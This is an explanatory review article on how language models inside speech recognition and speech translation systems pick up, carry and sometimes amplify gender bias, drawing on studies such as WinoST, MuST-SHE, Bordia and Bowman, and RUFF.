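# How language models bring gender bias into speech recognition and speech translation

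## What a speech system hears and what it expects

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text in the same language. It is used for video captions, dictation and voice assistants. Speech translation (ST) turns speech in one language into text or speech in another. The accuracy of a transcript is usually measured by its word error rate (WER), which is the number of words the system substituted, inserted or left out, divided by the number of words in a correct reference transcript. WER varies widely with the recording. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), Jurafsky and Martin give error rates for good systems of 2023–24 of about 1.4 per cent on cleanly read English audiobooks, 11 per cent on phone calls between relatives and 25.5 per cent on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

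A recording is seldom clear enough to identify every word, because speakers drop word endings, noise covers words, and some words, such as "their" and "there", sound the same. Speech systems therefore combine acoustic evidence with a language model (LM). Acoustic evidence is whatever the sound reveals about the words or the speaker. A language model gives probabilities to words based on the words before or around them. After "the actress forgot", it gives "her lines" a higher probability than "his lines", and that difference can decide the transcript if a cough covers the pronoun. The result is usually right. But "the mechanic forgot" contains no information about gender, so if the model gives "his" a higher probability, the difference can only come from patterns in its training text.

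### Where the language model sits

For decades, speech recognisers kept the two kinds of information in separate components. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) describes this classical architecture. An acoustic model scores how well a candidate string of words fits the sound, a language model scores how probable the string is as language, and a search procedure looks for the words with the best combined score. Developers train the language model on text alone and can retrain or replace it without changing the acoustic model, so it is fairly easy to check which component favoured a given word.

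End-to-end systems fold these components into a single neural network. In the common encoder-decoder form, which OpenAI's Whisper uses, an encoder converts the audio into a sequence of vectors. A decoder then writes the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on both the encoder's output and the tokens already written. *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) likened the encoder to the acoustic model of older systems and the decoder to their language model. Jurafsky and Martin call the decoder "essentially a conditional language model" and point out that it implicitly learns expectations about text from its training transcripts. Those expectations are the system's internal language model. Developers can also add an external language model trained on plain text, which is far easier to collect than text paired with speech. The external model can, for instance,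 rescore the decoder's best candidates, with a weight that the developers tune.

Some end-to-end recognisers have no such decoder. Those that use connectionist temporal classification (CTC) label each slice of encoded audio without reference to the labels already chosen. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* (López, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven systems, including two Meta models that share an encoder design but differ in what follows it. Averaged over seven languages, the CTC version had a WER of 21.46 per cent and the version with a language-model decoder 16.64 per cent. Most of the improvement was in substituted words. Other things changed along with the decoder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowledge of text. It does suggest why few developers would remove a language model to deal with its biases.

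The older approach to speech translation is the cascade, which first transcribes the speech and then passes the transcript to a text translation system or, more recently, a large language model (LLM). Expectations about text affect the output twice, first in the recogniser and then in the translator. The translator gets no audio, and as Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues observed in *Gender in Danger?* (2020), even a perfect transcript loses the pitch of the speaker's voice, which the translator can recover only if someone supplies it separately. A direct system avoids this loss by translating speech without first producing a transcript. It is usually an encoder-decoder like the recogniser above, except that its internal language model is learned from translations and so models the target language.

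A speech LLM attaches audio input to an existing large language model. In the usual design, described in *Encoder Awakening via Adapters* (2026), a speech encoder extracts features from the sound, a small network called a projector maps them into the space the LLM uses for text tokens, and the LLM writes the output. Canary-Qwen, one of the paper's examples, joins a speech encoder to the text model Qwen3-1.7B. Developers often fine-tune all three parts, adjusting the LLM through small added matrices. A popular recipe in *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) instead keeps the LLM frozen and trains only the projector. Any associations between gender and occupation that the LLM learned from text therefore remain in its weights when it processes audio. The language model, once a detachable component of speech systems, now also holds most of the parameters.

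All of these translation designs remain in use. *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared six speech LLMs with sixteen cascades and direct systems. Cascades were the most reliable overall, though the speech LLMs Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni matched or beat them in several settings. Systems with no LLM did worse than both, which gives developers a strong reason to rely more on text models.

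### How languages mark gender

How many chances a language model has to get gender wrong depends on the language it writes. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi et al., 2021) divides languages into three groups. Genderless languages, such as Finnish and Turkish, mark gender only in a few basic pairs like the Finnish *sisko* (sister) and *veli* (brother). Notional gender languages, such as English and Danish, also have gendered pronouns. In grammatical gender languages, such as Spanish, Italian and Arabic, every noun belongs to a class and other words agree with it. The English sentence "He is a good friend" has one gendered word. The Turkish equivalent has none, and the Spanish *él es un buen amigo* has four, or three if the speaker drops the pronoun.

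Translation from English into Italian therefore forces choices that the English speaker never made. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, give the example "I have become a student". The Italian for "become" is *diventato* if the speaker is a man and *diventata* if she is a woman. Nothing in the English words decides between them. A recogniser transcribing an Italian speaker has an easier job, since the speaker pronounces the final vowel and the system has only to write it down. For the translator, the one available cue is the voice, and it is an imperfect one: a voice is not a gender identity, and Conti and colleagues warn that a system can misgender people by assuming things from how they sound as well as by defaulting to the masculine. (They, like most researchers in this field, work with two genders only, and say so as a limitation.)

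Spanish requires "the nurse" to be either *el enfermero* or *la enfermera*, and the speaker's voice does not indicate which is correct, so a translator needs another cue. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Speech Translation* (Costa-jussà, Basta and Gállego, 2020) uses the sentence "The nurse sent the carpenter to the hospital because he was extremely cautious", in which "he" is meant to refer to the nurse. A translator has to work out that link, which linguists call coreference, and apply the pronoun's gender to a noun eight words earlier. Without the pronoun, the sentence would not specify the nurse's gender. Human translators face this problem too. Daphne du Maurier never gives the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*, and Savoldi and colleagues recount that translators into five languages with grammatical gender had to make the character a man or a woman.

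A speaker's voice can help a system choose the correct gender for one word and mislead it on another. Bentivogli and colleagues built their test set, MuST-SHE, from recorded TED talks and sorted its examples by whether the gender information is in the speaker's voice or in the words. When a woman says "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", her voice indicates the correct Italian, *sono nata e cresciuta*. When a man talks about a woman and "two of her dearest friends, these older women", the friends must be *amiche*, and a system that took their gender from his voice would get it wrong. In about half of the examples where the gender information is in the words, the speaker and the person described differ in gender.

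### Three harms that need separate measurements

"Gender bias" in speech technology covers at least three failures, and a good score on one is no guarantee about the others.

A system can use the wrong gendered word for a third person, an error that doesn't depend on who is speaking. In an example from Costa-jussà and colleagues, a construction worker asks a nurse for an examination "because he was the best". Their direct system translated the pronoun correctly, as *él era el mejor*, but made the nurse female, *la enfermera*.

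A speech translation system can also give the speaker the wrong gender. For example, a woman says that she has become a student, and the Italian translation uses the masculine *diventato* instead of *diventata*. Savoldi and colleagues count such errors as representational harm because they make women less visible in language. They also count them as allocational harm because some users get a worse service. A woman who has her biography translated must spend time correcting masculine forms that a man would not have to change.

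The remaining failure is less accurate recognition of one group's speech, which can happen without any gendered word. *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025) reports that the small version of Whisper got 11.69 per cent of words wrong for women and 9.07 per cent for men. López and colleagues found lower error rates for men in most of the eleven systems they tested, though Meta's seamless-m4t-v2-large did slightly better on women. NVIDIA's canary-1b-v2 had the largest gap, 17.1 percentage points. Part of that gap may have little to do with voices, because the model's output on Basque was close to random and the benchmark did not balance men and women across languages.

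The disadvantage doesn't simply follow from who is in the training data, either. In the study that reported the Whisper figures, the model was trained on different mixtures of speakers, and a set with no women produced the smallest gap, 0.06 points, though neither group got its best results with that set. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) examined models that transcribe individual speech sounds and found similar error rates for men and women in three of four datasets. In the fourth, one model did significantly worse on women. A language model that works on text alone has no access to the voice, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of this kind of gap, but it could contribute if the women and men in a test set talk about different things.

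Results from Papi and colleagues show that checking only translation quality for female speakers can miss a large gender bias. When translating sentences read aloud in English, Microsoft's speech LLM Phi-4-Multimodal scored 2.3 per cent higher on quality for women's recordings than for men's. On sentences about people in various occupations, its score for assigning the correct gender was 65.8 per cent lower for women than for men.

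### The claim about long-range context

Those occupation sentences come from WinoST, a test set that Costa-jussà and colleagues introduced in a paper first released in 2020 and published in 2022. The set has 3,888 English sentences, all in the voice of one American woman. Each sentence mentions two people and uses a pronoun that refers to one of them. The paper is mostly about translation, but in a short passage on transcription they also propose where gender bias in a recogniser would come from, and this section examines that claim.

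Speech recognition combines acoustic modelling with language modelling. The acoustic model makes little use of long context and tends to benefit from what is nearby. The language model takes long-range context into account, "and thus it may induce bias". Because recognition relies so heavily on sound, Costa-jussà and colleagues thought recognition systems would be less prone to contextual gender bias than translation systems.

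They presented this as an expectation, opening the passage with "We may expect", and ran no experiment that removed, replaced or weakened the language model to see whether the errors changed. To link language models to bias, they cite two earlier studies that tested only text models, not speech. Their own measurements point to a small effect. Their recogniser got 98.72 per cent of the pronouns right once they had set aside misspelled occupations.

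The part of the argument about sound depends on the system's design. The encoder that Costa-jussà and colleagues used includes a distance penalty, a term designed to make it favour nearby audio. Whisper's encoder works on a 30-second window, and every position in it can draw on every other. Such an encoder could in principle carry information about gender from one end of a sentence to the other without the decoder's help. The decoder receives audio as well as text, so language modelling in an end-to-end model is a function that part of the network performs, and an engineer can't remove it as a separate component.

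The claim also concerns transcription, where the recording normally contains the gendered word. If a recogniser writes "he" for "she", either the language model overrode what the speaker said, or noise hid the opening consonant and the language model supplied the word. In translation from English, the recording has no gendered word corresponding to *diventata*. A masculine default may override a cue in the speaker's voice, or there may have been no usable cue, and the Italian output is the same either way.

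## How a language model learns gendered associations, and whether it amplifies them

Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that the language model brings bias into speech recognition, and so assume that it has gendered associations. Language models acquire these from ordinary text as a by-product of learning to predict the next word.

### From counts to probabilities

In training, a language model is given a stretch of text and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model so that it would have given the actual next word a higher probability, and repeats this over millions or billions of words.

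Suppose a training text contains the phrase "the doctor said that" a hundred times, followed by "he" seventy times and "she" thirty times. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct word. If the model gives "he" the probability p and "she" the probability 1 − p, its average penalty is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This is lowest when p is 0.7, so the model does best by copying the proportions in the text. It learns these proportions in the same way it learns a rule of grammar, even if they only reflect which doctors people happened to write about.

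Real text seldom repeats a phrase that often, but a neural language model can form a preference anyway. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings. Training on "the surgeon forgot his gloves" therefore affects what the model predicts after "the doctor lost", even if "the doctor lost" never occurred in its training text.

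Pronouns near the name of an occupation in the training text are a cause of these associations. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) showed this with OLMo 2, an open model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The researchers took a partly trained version, searched the next batch of training documents for occupations on which the model was biased, swapped the pronouns in those documents to the other gender, and ran that stretch of training again. Then they gave the model sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which occupation the pronoun referred to. The original model did better when the pronoun matched the stereotype of the occupation than when it contradicted it. Swapping the pronouns narrowed this gap in models with one billion and seven billion parameters.

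Swapping pronouns did not remove every cause of the bias, and Nadkarni and colleagues had not expected it to, since they changed only a short stretch of training. The experiment also does not show how close a pronoun must be to the mention of an occupation to have an effect, because they swapped pronouns anywhere in a document that mentioned the occupation, whether or not the pronouns referred to the person in that occupation.

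### How the associations develop

In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia and saved copies of it during training to see when gendered associations appear. The model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier words.

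The model first had to learn which words are male and which are female. The researchers tested this with 82 pairs such as "he" and "she" or "son" and "daughter", checking whether a simple classifier could tell a word's gender from its embedding. The classifier was right about 85 per cent of the time after one pass through the training text and 93 per cent after three. Gender information also became concentrated in a single number in the embedding, which was useless for classification at the start but gave about 90 per cent accuracy by itself after four passes. That number mainly separated female words from all other words, while information about male words stayed spread across the rest of the embedding. Van der Wal and colleagues link this to an earlier finding that language models treat the masculine as the default and predict a feminine word only when there is explicit evidence for it.

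Occupations acquired gender associations in a similar way, and common words did so sooner. "Nurse", which occurs 783 times in the training text, became associated with women earlier than "receptionist", which occurs 66 times, though both ended up strongly female. "Nurse" is also more closely associated with female words in the text, so frequency may not be the whole explanation. Early in training, an occupation's frequency was the best predictor of how biased its embedding would be. Later, the embeddings' correlation with the share of men and women in each occupation in US labour statistics rose to about 0.4, although the model had access only to text. Counts of gendered words within 35 words of an occupation explained some, but clearly not all, of what the model had learned.

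These associations affected the model's behaviour. When the researchers removed the gender information from the embeddings, the model's comparisons of whole sentences became less biased too.

### Bordia and Bowman's test

Bias amplification means that a model's gender skew exceeds, by some stated measure, the skew in its training data. Bordia and Bowman (2019) looked for it in generated text in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, one of the two studies that Costa-jussà and colleagues cite for their remark about long-range context. They trained LSTM models on Penn Treebank, which is largely news; WikiText-2, from Wikipedia; and a sample of articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They then generated a million words from each model and compared the result with its training text.

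Their bias score for a word w is log(P(w|f) / P(w|m)). P(w|f) measures how strongly w is associated with female words such as "she" and "woman", and P(w|m) does the same for male words such as "he" and "man". A score of zero is neutral, a positive score means the word leans female, and a negative score means it leans male. A word twice as strongly associated with female words as with male ones has a score of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

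The score depends on which words count as being near w, and Bordia and Bowman used two definitions. The fixed window gives equal weight to the ten words on each side. The "infinite" window has no cut-off, but it multiplies a word's weight by 0.95 for each word of distance. The weight halves about every 13.5 words, and words more than fifty away make up only about 8 per cent of the total, so even this window captures little document-scale context. Both windows are ways of counting words in a finished text, and the study did not vary how much context the model itself could use.

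To compare the two texts word by word, they fitted a straight line: bias in the generated text = β × bias in the training text + a constant. A β above 1 would mean that associations had grown stronger overall, and a β below 1 that they had weakened. They also reported the mean absolute bias, which is the average distance of the scores from zero, and the spread of the scores (their standard deviation). With the fixed window, and before any attempt to reduce bias, the results were these:

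| Training text | Mean absolute bias: training → generated | Spread: training → generated | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.83 → 0.74 | 1.00 → 0.91 | 0.40 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.80 → 0.70 | 1.00 → 0.84 | 0.29 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.72 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.68 | 0.22 |

By these measures overall bias fell on all three collections. The infinite window gave similarly low slopes, of 0.38, 0.15 and 0.29.

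Some words, however, had scores further from zero in the generated text than in the training text. In the CNN/Daily Mail experiment, the score of "leadership" moved from −0.25 to −0.74 and that of "crying" from 0.28 to 0.70. Bordia and Bowman list over a hundred such words in an appendix, but they chose which words to list, so the appendix cannot show how common these shifts were. They described their results on amplification as "mixed".

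### Why a low slope is hard to interpret

On Penn Treebank, the generated text had nearly as much gendered association as the training text, but much of it was attached to different words. A β of 0.40 therefore doesn't mean that the model removed more than half of the bias. If every score had simply shrunk to 40 per cent of its size, the spread of the scores would have shrunk to 40 per cent as well, but it hardly changed. β is the slope of the fitted line, which equals the correlation between the two sets of scores multiplied by the ratio of their spreads. The correlation was therefore roughly 0.44, though the calculation is inexact because Bordia and Bowman dropped outliers before fitting the line.

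Chance could produce this pattern. If a rare word occurs, by chance, four times near "she" and once near "he", it gets a strongly female score in the training text, but the model, which also learns from similar words, may treat it as neutral. Many such words will flatten the line. This effect is called regression dilution, in which random error in the variable on the horizontal axis pulls the slope towards zero. If half of the variance in the training scores were noise, a model that reproduced the genuine associations perfectly would have a β of only 0.5.

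The published scores appear to be based on very few occurrences of each word. Of the fourteen female-leaning words listed for WikiText-2, five have the same score in the generated text, 0.88. Others differ from it by the logarithm of a simple ratio. For example, 1.58 is 0.88 plus the logarithm of 2, and 2.27 is 0.88 plus the logarithm of 4. Scores move in steps like these when the counts are small. To avoid the same problem, Van der Wal and colleagues left the pair "guy" and "gal" out of one of their measures, suspecting that rare words would distort it.

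So the low slopes are poor evidence that the models weakened real stereotypes, and no evidence that they strengthened them. But β was positive on every collection, so the models reproduced at least some of the gendered associations in their training text. This is a reason to expect a language model inside a speech recogniser to do the same, though it isn't evidence that long-range context is the cause.

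Bordia and Bowman also tried to reduce the bias. They identified the directions in the embeddings that separate pairs like "man" and "woman", and penalized other words during training if their embeddings lay along those directions. On Penn Treebank, a light penalty lowered β from 0.40 to 0.31 and barely affected how well the model predicted text, but a heavier one raised β to 0.45. They thought it "highly likely" that the models trained with the penalty still had significant bias that their measure could not detect.

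### Always choosing the likelier word

The best-known evidence of amplification comes from images. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to label photographs with an activity and the people or things involved in it. Women were the cooks in about 66 per cent of the training photographs of cooking, and in 84 per cent of the model's predictions for new ones. Zhao and colleagues measured amplification by taking the majority gender for each activity, subtracting its share in the training data from its share in the predictions, and averaging the differences. The average was 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 points for objects in a second collection of photographs. Amplification was larger where the training data were already very lopsided.

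Bordia and Bowman compared their results with those of Zhao and colleagues, but the two studies produced their outputs differently. Zhao and colleagues used the most probable answer for each photograph. Bordia and Bowman used sampling, which draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities.

The way a model chooses words can amplify a gender association even when its probabilities match the training text. In an invented example, a model has correctly learned that "he" follows "the doctor said that" in 70 per cent of cases and "she" in 30 per cent. If it completes the phrase a thousand times by sampling from these probabilities, it will write "he" about 700 times and "she" about 300 times. If it always picks the likelier word, it will write "he" all thousand times.

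Picking the more likely word does not always make a skew worse. Suppose that in half of all sentences about doctors the context gives "he" a probability of 95 per cent, and in the other half 45 per cent. The average is 70 per cent, but the model will write "he" and "she" equally often. The risk of worsening the skew is greatest when the context contains no useful information about gender, because the model then picks the same word every time.

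Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, measured both effects on the activity-labelling task. Amplification was 9.7 percentage points in the model's top answers and 3.2 points in the underlying probabilities. About two thirds of it therefore came from picking a single top answer. The rest was already in the probabilities, so the model had not accurately reproduced the skew in its training data. Jia and colleagues suspected overfitting, which makes a model too confident, but left the explanation open. After they corrected the probabilities to bring their average amplification close to zero, the top answers still amplified the skew by 6.7 points.

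Text translation systems show a similar effect with pronouns. They normally use beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step and looks for the most probable complete one. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) found that, for German into English, a system using sampling recovered 35 per cent of the instances of "she" in the reference translations, while one using beam search recovered 4 per cent. For "her", the figures were 33 and 2 per cent. To keep overall translation quality equal, the researchers gave the beam-search model far less training, which may account for part of the difference.

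Under beam search, their fully trained models also favoured the more frequent gender, which was not always the masculine. In translation into German, beam search increased the share of female pronouns. The German *sie* can mean "they" or "you" as well as "she", which makes it more common than *er* ("he"). *To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024) reports that beam search similarly favours sentence structures that are already frequent, and treats this preference as distinct from the amplification that comes from training data.

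The speech translation system that Costa-jussà and colleagues tested used beam search with five candidates, so a moderate masculine preference in its internal language model could have produced masculine forms almost every time, even if training had not amplified any bias.

### Amplified compared with what?

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) re-examined Zhao and colleagues' object-labelling findings and found that the results depended heavily on how bias was defined. The original measure treats an object as male-associated if men make up more than half of the people pictured with it. Ovens counted as male because men were 56 per cent of the people pictured with them. But men were 71.2 per cent of the people in the whole collection, so they appeared with ovens less often than their overall numbers would predict.

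They also noticed that the model labelled too many people as men, 75.6 per cent. When they adjusted its decision threshold so that it predicted men about as often as they occurred in the data, measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Almost all of it had come from a masculine default, a tendency to predict men whatever the object or person, rather than from stronger stereotypes about particular objects. Similarly, a translation system that used masculine forms for everybody would appear, on the original measure, to amplify the stereotype of every occupation in which men were the majority.

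Wang and Russakovsky instead propose a measure based on whether each pairing of gender and object is more common than the overall frequencies would predict. It gives separate results for how gender influences the predicted object and how the object influences the predicted gender. Zero means that the predictions are exactly as biased as the data, and a negative value means that the model has reduced the bias. But in simulations, *DPA* (2024) found that the measure stays at zero whenever the training data are balanced, no matter how biased the model's predictions are.

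Amplification is also hard to measure in free text because a sentence with a blank often has no correct answer. Wang and Russakovsky tested BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on sentences about occupations, and measured how much the occupation influenced its choice of pronoun. Amplification was 0.137 relative to an equal split between "he" and "she". It was 0.037, with a margin of error of 0.031, relative to how often the words occur together in Wikipedia, which is part of BERT's training data. It was −0.125 relative to US labour statistics. The model's output was the same in all three comparisons. Only the Wikipedia comparison tests whether BERT amplified its training data, and the amplification there was small.

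Researchers are still working out how to measure amplification in longer generated text. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) reviews several measures used for image captions and concludes that they can show how much a bias has grown, but not whether gender influenced the rest of the caption or the reverse.

### Larger and newer models

Some larger models have public training data, which can be compared directly with their output. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared the gender of people in various occupations in Dolma, a collection of training text, with the output of OLMo 7B, an earlier member of the OLMo family. The two correlated strongly, but across all occupations women were scarcer in the base model's output than in the data, which means the model amplified the imbalance. Changing how the model selected its words made little difference, so word selection, as in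 the 70:30 example, cannot explain every case of amplification.

OLMo 3, by contrast, overrepresents women. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted it to write stories about people with a given occupation and education but no stated gender, then used a classifier to identify the gender the model gave them. Even before post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant), the model made people female more often than expected from US labour statistics in nearly all of 84 occupations. The researchers then studied fifteen of these occupations closely, including some chosen because most workers are men but the model wrote about women.

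Each stage of post-training made female characters more likely. By the last stage, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those of the original model. If the original model chose a woman half the time, the final model would choose one about 76 per cent of the time. The female share rose across occupations, but the stereotyped differences between occupations remained.

The data used for fine-tuning, the first of those stages, do not explain the shift. They contained only 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones, and most of the fifteen occupations appeared there mainly with men. The result from Gadhia and colleagues is therefore a reason not to infer a model's skew from word counts alone. It also makes bias in speech LLMs harder to predict, because many of them start from a post-trained text model. Such a system might stereotype occupations strongly without the general masculine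 lean of older models, though stories in English are weak evidence about which gendered endings it would choose in Italian or Spanish.

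## How distant words influence a gendered word

A language model that associates surgeons with men can apply that association to a pronoun only if the text it uses includes "surgeon" or something else that suggests the profession. Words that would prevent a wrong pronoun, such as an earlier "she", must also be within that text to have an effect. A longer context gives the model access to both the words that trigger the association and the words that correct it, although Costa-jussà and colleagues treated long-range context as a source of bias.

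### How far back a language model can reach

An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. A five-gram model, for instance, uses only the previous four words. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, put the context limit for count-based models in working speech recognition and translation systems at 10 to 20 tokens. A model with such a short context can still show gender bias. If it has to continue "The surgeon was late because", and a "she" two sentences earlier is out of range, the occupation is its only clue to the surgeon's gender.

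A recurrent network, such as the LSTMs that Bordia and Bowman tested, has no fixed limit on how much preceding text it can use, but its running summary of that text gradually loses detail. For *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, then cut, shuffled or deleted parts of the preceding text at test time. The models benefited from about 200 tokens of context. Beyond the nearest 50 tokens, shuffling the words made almost no difference to the predictions, but replacing them with random words did, so the models were using the distant text as a rough record of the topic.

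Deleting function words more than 20 tokens back also had little effect, and Khandelwal and colleagues count pronouns as function words. An LSTM may therefore still be using "surgeon" and "hospital" when an equally distant "she" has almost no effect. This is only an inference, since the results are averaged over all next words, few of which would have been gendered.

Current large language models are transformers, which use attention. For each new token, the model weights every earlier token in its window using a learned measure of similarity, and combines their information accordingly. It can therefore use a word 500 tokens back as directly as the previous one.

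O'Connor and Andreas trained transformers on Wikipedia text and found that extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by roughly 4 per cent. To find out which features of distant text were useful, they damaged an extra 512 tokens of context in various ways, trained a model on each damaged version, and calculated how much of the benefit had gone:

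share lost = (L_damaged − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

L is the average penalty for the model's predictions, measured with the extra text damaged, intact or missing. A share of 0 means the damage was harmless, and a share of 1 means it made the extra text useless.

Shuffling words within groups of three in the damaged stretch removed 14 per cent of its benefit for predicting the 256 tokens after it, even though this can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man". Shuffling all the words removed 41 per cent, and deleting everything except the nouns removed less than 15 per cent. Replacing the stretch with still earlier text from the same document removed 55 per cent, so the model was using more than the general topic. A list of nouns contains occupations and names but no "she". On average, then, a transformer can get most of the benefit of distant text without any pronouns, though this average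 is weak evidence about the rare cases in which a pronoun is the only correct clue.

### Distance in the acoustic encoder

To identify a speech sound, a recogniser mostly needs that sound and its neighbours. Older acoustic models relied on this and used a separate normalisation step to reduce longer-lasting influences, such as the speaker's voice and the recording channel. *Self-Attentional Acoustic Models* (Sperber, Niehues and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a preference for nearby sound still helped in an encoder that used attention. On recorded TED talks, a version that could attend to any part of an utterance had a word error rate of 17.48 per cent. Blocking attention outside a window of five time steps reduced this to 16.17 per cent.

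The best version of that encoder used a penalty that grew with distance instead of a hard limit. The penalty followed a bell curve whose width the model learned, and this version reached 15.89 per cent when the curve started out wide. In the first attention layer, some components learned short ranges and others learned long ones. The second layer did not appear to benefit from a limit. The encoder also had recurrent layers above the attention layers, so even the five-step version could carry information across a whole utterance.

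The contrast with language models is weaker still in modern encoders. Self-attention has no positional limit unless developers add one, as *Gaussian Kernelized Self-Attention for Long Sequence Data* (2021) explains. According to *Transformer-based Acoustic Modeling for Hybrid Speech Recognition* (2019), an encoder can attend to an entire sequence, but many applications limit how far ahead it attends so they can transcribe speech as it arrives. At 150 words a minute, Whisper's 30-second window holds about 75 words, more than many of the passages in the text experiments below.

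Within a single utterance, an encoder may use context from as far away as a language model does, but the two probably use it differently. Distant audio helps an encoder adjust to a voice or a microphone, as Sperber and colleagues suggest, while distant words help a decoder predict the next word.

### Three routes from earlier text to a gendered word

A system might have to translate this invented passage into Spanish: "The surgeon phoned because she was running late. The operating theatre was still busy. The surgeon was tired and worried." The last sentence should be *La cirujana estaba cansada y preocupada*, in which four words are feminine.

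One way a system can choose the feminine form is through coreference. "She" refers to the surgeon, and the surgeon in the last sentence is the same person. A system that makes both links can get the surgeon's gender from the passage.

Association can influence a word's gender even when the model doesn't link the word to a pronoun. If the model associates "surgeon" and "operating theatre" with men, these words raise the probability of the masculine *el cirujano*, even when the passage refers to the surgeon as "she". If the passage were about a nurse, association would probably favour the feminine, which agrees with "she". A correct translation would then be poor evidence that the system had used the pronoun.

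Finally, the system's own earlier output also guides the decoder. If the system begins the last sentence with *El cirujano*, it will very probably continue with *estaba cansado y preocupado* to make the adjectives agree, and one wrong choice then produces four wrong words. A correct *La cirujana* would make the feminine adjectives more likely in the same way. In transcription, if a recogniser writes "he" where the speaker said "she" of the surgeon, the error becomes part of its context and could affect a later pronoun that is unclear in the recording.

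A system that translates one sentence at a time cannot use coreference for the last sentence, because "she" is two sentences earlier. The last sentence still contains "surgeon", so the system can still use that word's gender association.

### When the passage mentions someone else

Coreference becomes harder when a passage also mentions a second person with a different pronoun. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset called RUFF to test this. Each example begins by introducing a person and their pronoun, such as an accountant referred to as "her". Up to five sentences about somebody else may follow, such as a taxpayer referred to as "their". The last sentence returns to the accountant, and the model must supply the missing pronoun. The dataset has more than five million examples, covering 60 occupations and four sets of pronouns: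 "he", "she", singular "they" and the newer "xe".

The researchers tested 37 language model versions from nine families, using three samples of 2,160 examples for each number of intervening sentences. For most of the models, they took the most probable of the four possible pronouns as the answer. Without an introduction, the models favoured "he" and its other forms. When there was an introduction and the passage mentioned nobody else, the models could mostly reuse the right pronoun, and the best model was correct 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy was highest for "he", followed by "she", and lower still for "they" and "xe".

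A single sentence about another person lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Two people who tried a sample of the examples, which had up to five such sentences, each got 99.8 per cent right.

As the number of intervening sentences rose above one, decoder-only models, which use only the words before the current position, became steadily less accurate. With five intervening sentences, the largest Llama 2 model was correct 37 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random choice. Encoder-only models, which use the text on both sides, partly recovered, and MosaicBERT reached 87 per cent. The text models inside speech LLMs are usually decoder-only.

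Gautam and colleagues then separated errors in which a model repeated the other person's pronoun from errors in which it returned to the pronoun it had predicted without any context. Together, these made up 74 to 93 per cent of the errors that the researchers could classify. Decoder-only models mostly repeated the other person's pronoun, and the share of errors of this kind rose to nearly 85 per cent as sentences were added. Encoder-only models increasingly returned to their original prediction. So when a decoder-only model writes "he" for a female surgeon, the cause may be a man mentioned in the previous sentence rather than a stereotype about surgeons.

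RUFF cannot isolate the effect of distance, because each added sentence both lengthens the gap and contains a competing pronoun. The 34-point average also includes "they" and "xe", so it is not an estimate for "he" and "she" alone.

*GRUFF* (2026), a German version of the test, found that sentences about another person still sharply reduced accuracy. This happened even though German articles and nouns also mark gender, which might be expected to prevent some errors. In most errors, the models again repeated the other person's pronoun. The extra marking did help encoder-only models when there was only one such sentence. They did worst with two in German, but with one in English.

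### When a description outweighs a stated gender

Stereotyped descriptions can also change a translation when the correct pronoun is only a few words away. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2024), in *WMT24 Test Suite*, tested this by having systems translate short passages of fictional dialogue into Spanish, Czech or Icelandic. The characters describe themselves or each other with adjectives that must take the right gender in translation.

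Some passages have a first-person speaker of unknown gender and differ only in the adverb that describes how the speaker talks. In Czech, the system CUNI-MH made the speaker's adjective masculine 62 per cent of the time after stereotypically masculine adverbs, such as "suavely", and 5 per cent of the time after stereotypically feminine ones, such as "gently". It was the most affected system in Czech, but most systems shifted by more than 10 percentage points. Neither gender would be an error in these passages, so they show the effect of association when coreference doesn't indicate the speaker's gender.

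In other passages, "she said" or "he said" gives the gender of a character, such as a "chaste secretary", who is talking about herself or himself. In Spanish, GPT-4 gave the adjectives the correct gender 99.0 per cent of the time when the character's gender matched the stereotype and 52.7 per cent when it contradicted the stereotype. The open model Aya 23 fell from 100 to 65.5 per cent. These were among the most affected systems, and the descriptions had little effect on about half of those tested. The scores exclude translations that avoided a masculine or feminine form.

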